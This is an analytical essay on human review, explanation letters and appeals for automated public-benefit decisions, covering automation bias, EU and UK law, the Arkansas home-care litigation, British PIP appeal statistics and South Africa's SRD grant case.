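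The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and had shown them how it weighed each characteristic. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, and some professionals overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

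This is strong evidence that a warning does not make people resist a biased system, but it may understate what caseworkers can do. The stakes were only a few euros. The generic model also fitted the data better than the fair one, with an accuracy of about 91 per cent against 85, so following it may have been a reasonable way to earn more. The researchers deliberately gave the models only details that the professionals could also see, and the professionals had no extra letter or phone call to go on, whereas the hotline staff in Allegheny County did.

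Doctors also struggle to catch a system's mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for invented patients made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. An agency that adds an explanation to every score may therefore make caseworkers more confident in the wrong scores as well as the right ones.

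Researchers have had more success with cognitive forcing, in which people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests this for some cases. It also suggests adding randomly chosen people to the list of those the software has flagged, so that the caseworker cannot assume everyone on it is suspicious. Both methods should help, but a caseworker who decides first has to do most of the work that the software was meant to save.

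### Half an hour or five minutes

Suppose an agency has 40,000 cases a year and a proper review takes 30 minutes. Reviewing every case would take 20,000 hours, or about 13 full-time staff working 1,500 hours a year each. If each review took 5 minutes, roughly as long as a Polish profiling interview, the agency would need about 2 staff.

An agency that bought the software to cut costs will find it hard to pay for the other 11. If deciding a case by hand used to take 40 minutes, a thorough review uses up three-quarters of the expected saving. The budget can therefore determine how good the review will be before the agency hires any reviewers.

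Instead of having two people spend five minutes on every case, the agency could have them spend half an hour on each case in which the software proposes to refuse, reduce or stop a payment. They would have time for up to 6,000 of these. This would leave some mistakes unreviewed, such as an award that the software approved but set too low. I would still expect claimants to be better off, because five minutes is rarely enough to read a file.

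### Green's case against relying on review

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes on its own. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and the remaining seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". The collection is not a representative sample, since ten of the documents concern risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare that were already controversial.

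Green's first objection is that these policies assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. In the studies he reviews, people struggle to judge whether a prediction is good, and when they depart from it they usually make things worse. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often disagree with risk scores, but they tend to do so to detain people the tool would have released, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

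One reason to expect this is that agencies buy a predictive tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green draws here on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called such checking an impossible task for the human monitor.

His other objection is that oversight policies make bad systems acceptable. An agency can praise a tool for being more objective than its staff and, when critics point to errors, reply that staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service made this defence of its algorithm for sorting jobseekers, calling it a "second opinion". When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person using the tool. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the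 time.

Courts can make the same mistake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may only support decisions the judge would have reached anyway. To improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and then its accuracy matters.

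I find the second objection more convincing than the first. Much of the evidence about poor overrides comes from experiments in which ordinary people made predictions from the same data as the algorithm, or from American courts, where judges consider more than the risk that the tool predicts. Green cites the hotline in Allegheny County as an exception, and he accepts that better training and design could help somewhat. But his point about legitimacy holds even if caseworkers are fairly good at review. If a system is too inaccurate to use alone, the agency ought to show that its reviewers make it accurate enough, and few agencies have tried. Green would go further and forbid an agency to adopt an algorithm until it had publicly justified the choice and won approval.

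### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that include decisions national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Because of the word "solely", an agency can have an official approve each result and then argue that the article does not apply. European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole with guidelines that require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

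The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have been responsible for a decision.

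A public agency that almost always follows a score from another body is in much the same position as the bank. An override rate of 0.58 per cent would be good evidence that it draws strongly on the score, but the court did not say how much agreement is too much. The case also concerned a score passed from one organisation to another, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when an agency's own software advises its own staff. The EDPS's 2025 paper, which does not offer a legal interpretation, suggests that in both situations an organisation should presume the process is automated if staff rely heavily on recommendations.

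Agreement with the system is a flawed test of human review, because if a system is right 99 per cent of the time, good reviewers will agree with it about 99 per cent of the time. An agency worried about Article 22 might respond to this test by encouraging a few unnecessary overrides, which would improve its legal position but make some decisions worse. Regulators also need the system's error rate, for the same reason that the ceiling formula includes it.

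Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. But the act also lets agencies use software alone for many more significant decisions, provided that they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which many sickness and disability claims contain.

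This moves much of the human review to after the decision, for people who ask for it, which takes far less staff time. If 5 per cent of 40,000 claimants asked, half-hour reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job. A reviewer with half an hour and a letter from the claimant explaining what is wrong should also catch more mistakes than one who glances at every file. Green objects that people have to act after the decision has already harmed them, and many lack the means to act or do not know that they can.

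Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, and disregarding or reversing that output. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This may not achieve much, judging by how the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment responded to the warning they received. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. For benefit systems, these duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

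The Act covers authority and skill quite directly. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, so time counts only as part of "support". The articles also don't protect a caseworker who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong. The counsellors in Poland had the formal power to change a profile, so an agency could probably reproduce most of their working conditions and still argue that it complied with the Act.

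Data protection authorities give more practical guidance. The Dutch Data Protection Authority advises organisations to ask how many assessments each person makes in a day, whether there is a minimum number, and whether staff feel free to disagree. It warns that people will hesitate to go against an algorithm if their employer punishes mistakes harshly. It doesn't specify how long an assessment should take, because this depends on the decision. The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*.

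An EDPS paper lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and "fitting intentions". The last means that the reviewer wants to protect the people affected, which is difficult if managers measure performance by cases closed. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the EDPS had followed the paper with a checklist for EU institutions by July 2026.

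These questions are useful to an agency that wants good review, but one that doesn't could answer most of them with a policy document. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the law should also require continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works. The lack of this requirement seems to me the most important gap, because the conditions in the guidance matter only if they lead reviewers to correct errors.

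### Why agencies should keep human review

Despite this evidence, reviewers are still worth paying for, mainly because some facts never reach the software. For example, a claimant's flat may have flooded, their file may have been swapped with that of someone with the same name, or they may have missed an interview because of an operation. Improving the model won't help if these facts are not in its data. A caseworker who talks to the claimant can learn them in a minute and correct the decision the same day. Otherwise, the claimant would have to appeal.

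Human review can be worth paying for even when caseworkers can catch only a small share of errors. If they correct 100 errors out of 800, 100 households avoid losing a payment or having to fight for it. A month without money can put a family living on a subsistence benefit behind on rent, and winning an appeal later does not undo this. The expected harm from a wrong refusal is often much larger than the cost of half an hour of a caseworker's time.

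Caseworkers can also notice patterns. One who sees the same strange result ten times in a week may have found a fault that affects thousands of people. This helps only if caseworkers have somewhere to report the fault and somebody reads the reports. If software decides everything alone, the agency may hear of such a fault only when the people it has harmed complain.

A law that requires meaningful review also lets claimants argue that they did not get it, and a court can ask how long the official spent on the file. Green's critics could fairly say that removing the requirement would not make agencies more cautious, and that many would automate more. Green objects to treating oversight as a remedy for a bad system, but he does not want to abandon it in favour of autonomous algorithms.

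So agencies should rely on reviewers mostly to bring in facts about one person. Agencies should not expect reviewers to detect that a model is slightly too harsh on single mothers, because no one case would reveal it. They also should not use reviewers to justify a system they would otherwise consider too inaccurate.

An agency can test its reviewers without understanding the software. Airports check their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. A benefits agency could similarly add 200 test files with known errors to its reviewers' normal queue over a few months, making sure that no real payment depended on them. If the reviewers caught 150, the agency could reasonably rely on them for errors of that kind. If they caught 20, it would know that about nine in ten such errors were getting through, and it could try giving the reviewers more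 time before blaming them.

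## Getting notice, reasons and evidence

Caseworkers miss many of a system's mistakes, so the person who receives the decision often has to find them. That person usually knows the facts of their case better than anyone at the agency, but does not know how the agency used them.

People who want to contest a decision first need to know that it was made. Some systems reduce a payment or move an application into a slower queue without telling the person affected. People also need to know that software played a part, so that an adviser knows where to look. They need the facts and the rule that produced the result, and they need to know what evidence would show it to be wrong, such as a bank statement, a doctor's letter or a paragraph of the regulations.

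People without this information may need a lawyer to find even a simple fault. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes how Michigan refused public health insurance to a disabled woman after she lost her private cover. The attorney who helped her overturn the refusal attributed it to an IT error.

### One refusal in four letters

In an invented example, a woman earns £1,000 every four weeks and applies for a benefit with an income limit of £1,200 a month. The regulations convert four-weekly pay into a monthly figure by multiplying it by 13 and dividing by 12. This gives £1,083.33, so she qualifies.

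The agency's software makes two mistakes, either of which would have been enough to refuse her claim. It counts £150 a month in rent from a lodger who moved out in March, because nobody updated the record. It also skips the conversion and adds up the pay she received during the calendar month. Her employer paid her on 1 May and 29 May, so the software calculates her income as £2,150 and refuses the claim.

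| What the letter tells her | Can she find the lodger mistake? | Can she find the pay mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| She does not qualify | No | No |
| Her income is over the limit | No | Only by luck |
| The data: pay of £1,000 on 1 May and £1,000 on 29 May, rent of £150 | Yes | Probably not |
| The data, the regulation, and the sum £1,000 + £1,000 + £150 = £2,150 | Yes | Yes |

If the letter gives no reason, she can only say that she disagrees. If it mentions her income, she can send payslips, and a careful reviewer might then spot the problem. A reviewer who only reruns the software will get £2,150 again. She is unlikely to mention the lodger because she does not know he is still in her file.

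A list of the data lets her get the lodger entry removed at once. But both pay entries are true, so she has no reason to dispute them. The agency subtracts the £150, recalculates her income as £2,000 and refuses her again. If the letter also sets out the regulation and the calculation, she can see that the agency has treated pay from two paydays as one month's income. A volunteer at an advice centre could confirm this with a calculator.

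The letter has to cite the law itself as well as the software's version of it. Without the citation, "We add up all the pay you received in the month" sounds reasonable to someone who has never seen the law's conversion rule.

### Five ways for a challenge to fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, a study of legal disputes over algorithms, distinguishes five kinds of contestation failure:

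- **Opacity:** the person does not know why the agency decided as it did.
- **Explanation without evidence:** the person has a reason but cannot check it. Stewart's example is someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73.
- **Evidence without a forum:** the person could show the mistake but has nowhere to take it.
- **A forum without standards:** an appeal exists, but nothing limits how the reviewer decides it.
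- **Standards without remedies:** the person wins and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error and leaves it on the record.

Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on opacity, and that an explanation does little for people who cannot test it. Stewart cites 168 cases from 2012 to 2025, 120 of which had ended. Of those 120, people who obtained evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109 cases, and people who obtained none won one of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. People with evidence won 94 per cent of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

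We can't conclude much from these numbers. Lawyers prefer cases they can prove, so the people with evidence probably had stronger cases to start with. Stewart accepts this and does not claim that access to evidence caused the wins. A single researcher classified all the cases, and the number of finished cases without evidence is 11 in one table and 13 in another. The paper's case list also shows that Uber and Lyft drivers lost three of the cases because arbitration clauses kept them out of court, so better evidence would not have helped them.

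The argument is stronger than the statistics, but it applies better to some systems than to others. When a decision follows fixed rules, a complete explanation is also evidence, because the reader can redo the calculation. But if the decision uses a statistical score, the reader cannot tell, even from a letter listing every factor, whether the model weighed them sensibly or treated similar people alike.

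Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation" for such cases. The claimant would get access to a test copy of the version of the system that made the decision, and could change the inputs up to 50 times to see whether the result changed. The agency would not have to reveal any code. The woman in the invented example could move her second payday from 29 May to 1 June and see the refusal change to an award. She would then have good evidence of a fault without having read the regulations, but she would have to think of changing the date. Stewart concedes that many people would need professional help, and suggests standard sets of tests and publicly funded testing services.

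### Home care in Arkansas

A challenge in Arkansas got far solely on the ground that reasons were missing. The state's ARChoices programme pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. It is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and in 2018 it served about 8,800 people.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a 2017 guide for people fighting cuts, describes how an algorithm took over from nurses in setting people's hours of care. For years a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours they needed. Until 2013 the nurses asked roughly 30 questions. The state then introduced a questionnaire with more than 280, but nurses still set the hours. From January 2016 an algorithm used about 60 of the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours that the nurse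 could not change.

The state said that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials approved the new programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. Davis (2018) reports in *Judge: End care-hours setup* that in a May 2016 review, 47 per cent of the people assessed with the tool had lost hours, 43 per cent had gained hours and 10 per cent saw no change. Among seven people who later sued, the losses were often 40 to 56 per cent of their hours, and they described going without food and lying in soiled clothing, according to Midpage's summary of the court record.

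The director of the agency's responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no colleague who could explain it. The agency had also lost the data it had used to work out the hours for each group. Of 196 people who appealed before the first court ruling, nine won, according to Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the main lawsuits. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds.

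One of those lawsuits concerned Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old whose entitlement had fallen to 35 hours a week. At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the professor who had developed the method, to work out Jacobs's group from her assessment. Fries's answer differed from the one the state's software had given. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that Jacobs would get her hours back.

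The software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. Fries later reported that this had reduced care for about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, though he did not accept that it was an error, since New York used the same version. The lawsuits also exposed a mistake, which the supplier admitted, in how it had coded cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that the faults cut the care hours of hundreds of people, who had little chance to challenge the cuts without the lawsuit. A letter listing the conditions that had counted might have exposed the diabetes problem much earlier, because a diabetic would have asked why diabetes wasn't on the list.

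In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs because the agency had not properly told her why it was cutting her care. The court rejected her claim that the programme had no ascertainable standards, and it did not forbid the algorithm. It ordered the agency to explain reductions in plain terms, refer specifically to the method, and be as specific as it reasonably could about the person's health conditions. A hearing officer had already reversed a cut to a man's care for the same reason, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

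Arguments about notice suit courts with no technical staff, because a judge does not need to evaluate the algorithm to see that a letter explains nothing. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a later ruling, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit listed similar decisions about care cuts in Idaho, Alaska, North Carolina and Illinois, most of them at a preliminary stage. The only explanation in the Illinois notice was that the cut was "based on the individual assessment and the medical documents provided". *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes, likewise advises challengers to argue about procedural rights rather than only about technical faults.

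The drawback is that an agency can improve its letters and still keep the system. Arkansas began listing which answers had changed since a person's last assessment, but kept using the algorithm. A second argument about notice, this time to the public, stopped its use. Seven people sued in state court because the agency's announcement of its new rules had not mentioned the change in method. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the agency from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly. The agency put an emergency rule into effect four days later, and Griffen blocked that rule too.

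The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that De Liban wanted nurses to set the hours again in the meantime, but federal Medicaid officials would not allow it. In January 2019 the state moved to a different scoring tool, under which 30 per cent of the people on the programme were ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban's own account. More lawsuits followed, again partly about unclear notices. The Eighth Circuit held in 2022 that the right to adequate notice was clearly established, so immunity did not protect officials from a personal claim at that stage. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and promised better explanations.

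Such victories depend on the court being able to offer a remedy. The Eighth Circuit (2025) did not decide whether Nebraska's Medicaid termination notices were good enough, because it held that the state's immunity barred the claim. A petition to the Supreme Court, published by SCOTUSblog (2026), argues that six federal appeals courts take the opposite view of such suits and only two take this one.

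### Technological due process

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, had proposed remedies for much of this in a 2008 article, *Technological Due Process*. One of her examples was Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software and pregnant women were refused Medicaid as a result.

Citron's central proposal is an audit trail, in which the software would record the facts and rules it applied at each step of a decision so that the agency could print them in the letter. Officials who hear appeals would learn about automation bias and have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. She also wanted agencies to publish their source code, test the software against invented cases with known answers, let the public comment on new rules before programmers encode them, and leave discretionary decisions to people.

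She also argued that expert witnesses can be worth their cost. American courts weigh the value of an extra safeguard against its expense, and an expert is rarely worth the money when only one claimant's benefit is at stake. But a software fault affects everyone the rule applies to, so paying one expert may correct thousands of decisions.

An audit trail would produce the most detailed of the four letters almost automatically, so it is probably the most useful of these ideas for an agency with few specialists. In Arkansas, it would have shown which conditions the software had counted. It works less well for a statistical model, because the trail might be several hundred weights that the claimant couldn't interpret.

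### What European law requires

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the problem of unreadable explanations in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer relied on the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

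The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to get from the person's data to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

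This is a good standard for a letter, and stricter than what many agencies do now. But the agency still chooses which changes to describe. It could truthfully tell the woman in the invented example that she would have qualified with £950 less income. She earns about £1,083 a month, so she would realise that the agency had the wrong total but not know where that total came from. The right also may not apply where officials genuinely review the software's advice.

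Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when an official signs the decision. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system. Without this notice, few people would know to ask for an explanation.

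The article does not require the "main elements" to include the data or the calculation, and it gives a person no way to test the system. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The woman in the invented example would probably have to rely on the GDPR or national law, because the Act is unlikely to cover software that only follows fixed rules. Benefit claimants also probably cannot use the article before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

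### What people need besides a letter

Most proposals about explanations come from lawyers and computer scientists. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who might receive an explanation. All had rented out their homes to holidaymakers, and their knowledge of AI varied. The researchers presented a scenario in which the person had been flagged for an illegal rental by a system that was designed for Amsterdam but that the city had never used. After someone reported an address, the system was to estimate the probability of illegal letting from data on the property and its residents.

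The participants wanted information that helped them understand the decision and do something about it. They also wanted to know who was responsible, to discuss the decision with an official or an outsider such as a legal adviser, and to get help from the city and from others in the same position in challenging it. An agency could meet some of these needs cheaply by putting a name and telephone number on the letter, if the person who answers can see the calculation and has the authority to correct it. The interviews were about an imaginary accusation, and people with a home to let are likely to find officials less intimidating than most benefit claimants do.

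Visa applicants in Canada have had no such conversation. The immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications by risk, which affects how officers handle them. It has published a review by the National Research Council and an impact assessment, which is a standard questionnaire whose scored answers determine the safeguards a system needs. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

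The documents emphasise transparency and safeguards, but they did not help applicants understand their own cases. Applicants compared refusals and waiting times with strangers and tried to work out the criteria together. Their experience also varied with where they came from, although the department describes one uniform procedure. The delay itself harmed many of them, and the impact assessment did not adequately capture that harm. Lawyers have separately complained about generic refusals written with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses files for officers. The department says Chinook makes no decisions.

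People who post about their visas are probably more worried or more often refused than the average applicant, so the study cannot show how common this confusion is. It does suggest that publishing documents about a system is a poor substitute for explaining a decision. For example, an applicant can read the whole impact assessment and still not know which bank statement the officer doubted.

### Fraud and cost

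Explaining eligibility rules in detail carries little risk of helping people cheat, because the income limit and the conversion of four-weekly pay are already in published law. The risk is greater when the reasons reveal the signals an agency uses to select claims for checking.

An agency can keep such a signal secret and still give proper reasons, because a refusal should depend on what its investigators find, such as wages the claimant did not report. If they find nothing they are willing to put in a letter, the agency has little ground for refusing the claim. People whose payments stop during an investigation are harder to protect, but the agency should at least tell them that it has suspended the payment and which documents would settle the matter.

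If even this would reveal too much, Stewart suggests that a licensed representative could examine the system on the claimant's behalf, or that the agency could disclose its reasons after a delay. Few countries have such representatives, and somebody would have to train and pay them. A delay also seriously harms someone who has no money for food.

The work needed to give reasons depends largely on when the agency plans for it. A new program can easily store each figure and print it in the letter. Adding this to an old system with an outdated specification may take months, because somebody first has to find out what the program does. Checking the letters is a smaller problem. If an agency refuses 6,000 claims a year and a caseworker spends ten minutes checking the reasons in each letter, the checks take 1,000 hours a year, or about two-thirds of a full-time job.

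Test access would cost more. Stewart estimates that it would cost less than a tenth as much as deploying a system. He bases this partly on American credit reporting, where about 4 per cent of consumers dispute something each year and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. A credit dispute often concerns a single record, so the estimate is probably too low for benefits.

Longer letters can also be worse. After the first ruling in Arkansas, people received a notice, a care plan and an 18-page assessment report, and Legal Aid still had to teach them what to look for. Letters should therefore put the sum and the rule on the first page and the rest of the record after them.

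American agencies will soon have to write many more of these letters. In 2027 Medicaid and the federal food aid programme will introduce stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, and states are giving some of the resulting work to AI, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Someone who reports slightly different incomes on two applications can lose a benefit they are entitled to. If the letter shows both figures, they can explain the difference in a phone call.

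## Who manages to appeal, and who does not

A claimant whose letter sets out the facts, the rule and the sum still has to dispute the decision, usually within a few weeks. Many people with a good case never do. The share of mistakes that appeals correct is therefore a product of two rates:

share of errors corrected = share of wrongly treated people who appeal × their success rate

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 8 per cent of them are wrong. If 10 per cent of the 8,000 people affected appeal and 70 per cent of those win, appeals correct 560 decisions and leave 7,440 wrong.

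Better tribunals would not help much here. A tribunal that decided all 800 of these appeals correctly would put right another 240 decisions. Doubling the number of people who appeal, with the success rate still at 70 per cent, would put right another 560.

### Why people give up

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. Claimants who disagree with a decision must first ask for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, normally within one month. For DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), researchers interviewed 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not asked for a review.

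Some of the 20 claimants were content with their award. Others were worn out, or expected a review to change nothing. Several could not remember the letter mentioning a way to challenge the decision. Poor English and trouble with interpreters also affected whether people went ahead. Claimants with anxiety found registering a dispute by telephone stressful, and others struggled to print and post their evidence, so the disability behind a claim can make it harder to dispute the refusal. The study has too few interviews to show how common each reason is.

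Fear and debt also discourage people from appealing. A reconsideration can lower a PIP award as well as raise it, so someone with a small award may decide not to ask for one. A person who has received a demand for repayment may worry that disputing it will lead to a fraud investigation. Someone two months behind on rent has more urgent letters to deal with first.

Some tribunals charge fees. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), which gives official figures for England, Wales and some British-wide tribunals, reports that 17 per cent of the cases the immigration tribunal closed between April and June 2026 ended because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Another 9 per cent were invalid or late, and judges decided fewer than half of the closed cases. Australians can appeal benefit decisions for free, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024)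 notes that people may still lack the resources or knowledge to appeal, and that many have no representative.

Online forms also exclude some people. In *The automated gatekeepers of CT’s safety net*, an opinion article about Connecticut, Scott (2026) points out that people need a working phone, data, digital literacy, time and a service in a language they read to get access online.

### Why success rates are not error rates

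British benefit claimants who reach a hearing usually win. Between April and June 2026 they won 60 per cent of hearings overall, 67 per cent of those about PIP and 45 per cent of those about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Officials decide PIP claims after a health assessment, so these figures don't measure software errors, but they suggest that few mistakes ever reach a judge.

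DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks the department's initial decisions after assessments between 2021 and 2025. Tribunal hearings overturned only 3 per cent of these decisions. About a third of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal, and the department conceded 19 per cent of those appeals before the hearing.

A minister could quote the 3 per cent and a campaigner the 67 per cent, and neither would be giving the error rate. People who persist through two stages probably have stronger cases than those who stop, and a tribunal may hear evidence that the department never had. So 67 per cent is likely to be too high. The 3 per cent leaves out everyone who gave up, and everyone whose decision the department corrected earlier. (Over the five years to April 2026, 28 per cent of reconsiderations changed the award.)

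The success rate of appeals can also stay the same while the number of errors changes. If the agency in the example had made 2,000 mistakes instead of 8,000, and people had appealed and won at the same rates, the success rate would still be 70 per cent. If another 200 people, whose refusals were correct, had appealed and lost, the rate would have fallen to 56 per cent without any change in the number of mistakes. Finding the error rate requires checking the cases of people who did not appeal.

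Those who do appeal face a long wait. The median PIP reconsideration took 79 days in January 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. The benefit cases that the tribunal closed that spring had taken it an average of 37 weeks. The tribunal received 46,000 appeals that quarter, 55 per cent more than a year before, and closed 31,000.

### The South African grant

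In South Africa, people appeal in very large numbers and almost always lose. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, less than half of what the national statistics office considers the minimum for food. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported in November that about 8 million people receive it.

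Since April 2022 people have had to apply online, and software vets the applications. The judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes two checks. In one, the South African Social Security Agency looks for the applicant's name in government records of taxpayers, students with state funding and people with unemployment insurance, among others. In the other, it asks the bank whether more than R624 entered the applicant's account that month. The agency repeats both checks every month, and if the results conflict, it uses the bank's answer.

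Both rules are simple and can go wrong in obvious ways. The government does not update its records regularly, so a person who lost a job last year may still appear employed. The bank check counts every deposit, but a deposit may be a loan or money the applicant is receiving for someone else, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

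The 2022 rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April that year. The limit rose to R624 after a civil society organisation sued and the government settled.

An applicant has 90 days to appeal, again online, to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. The rules forbid any evidence not included with the original application, and the application form has no place for extra documents. A woman whom the agency refused because her brother had lent her R700 therefore cannot send the tribunal a note from him.

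The agency's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, defended this process in 2026. He argued that refused applicants learn the reason and can correct the relevant record, after which the tribunal checks the records again (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). That might help someone whose old employer never reported that they had left, if they can get the record changed within 90 days. It does not help the woman with the loan, because her bank's record is accurate.

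The government approved roughly 112,000 of about 10 million appeals, or about 1 per cent, in one financial year, according to figures in the Graaff-Reinet Advertiser (2024). Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the organisations challenging the rules, told the appeal court in 2026 that there were a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent failed. Because the agency decides eligibility month by month, one person may account for several appeals. John Mokoele, the department's director of appeals, attributed the refusals to better data checks, which had detected ineligible people. He told The Citizen that most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results".

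The 1 per cent success rate looks too low, because many of the refusals appear to have been wrong. A 2021 report by a university research unit, which the challengers cited, estimated that the system wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The estimate is rough because it relies on what officials said about the age of the unemployment data and on how often people change jobs. But even if the true number were a tenth as large, it would be four times the number of appeals that succeeded that year.

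The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in July 2023, with sworn statements from 79 grant applicants describing wrongful refusals. Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria did not need to examine any software. The government did not contradict the statements, both sides accepted that the government's records were unreliable, and the agency had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports. During the case the government also conceded that the appeal was too narrow.

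Twala ruled in January 2025 that the online-only rule, the record checks and the bank check were unconstitutional. He added "or at the offices of the Agency" to the rule on applications, and deleted "not" from the rule on appeals so that people could submit new evidence. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that a person had a legal right to. The judgment also struck down the R624 limit and the R370 grant as too low, and gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising them. He sided with the government on two questions in the online form about how applicants supported themselves.

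The Treasury had argued that the checks prevented fraud, that online applications were more efficient, and that the narrower definition of income would add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant. Twala agreed that a scheme this large needs safeguards, but concluded that the government was using these ones to keep eligible people out and save money.

Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and in South Africa an appeal ordinarily suspends the original order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at the agency's offices. The government pointed to self-service kiosks there, but Brickhill said only some offices had them, as a pilot. Van Eeden warned that having staff process the 15 million people on the system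 would cause "administrative paralysis". Brickhill answered that only new applicants who could not apply online would use the offices.

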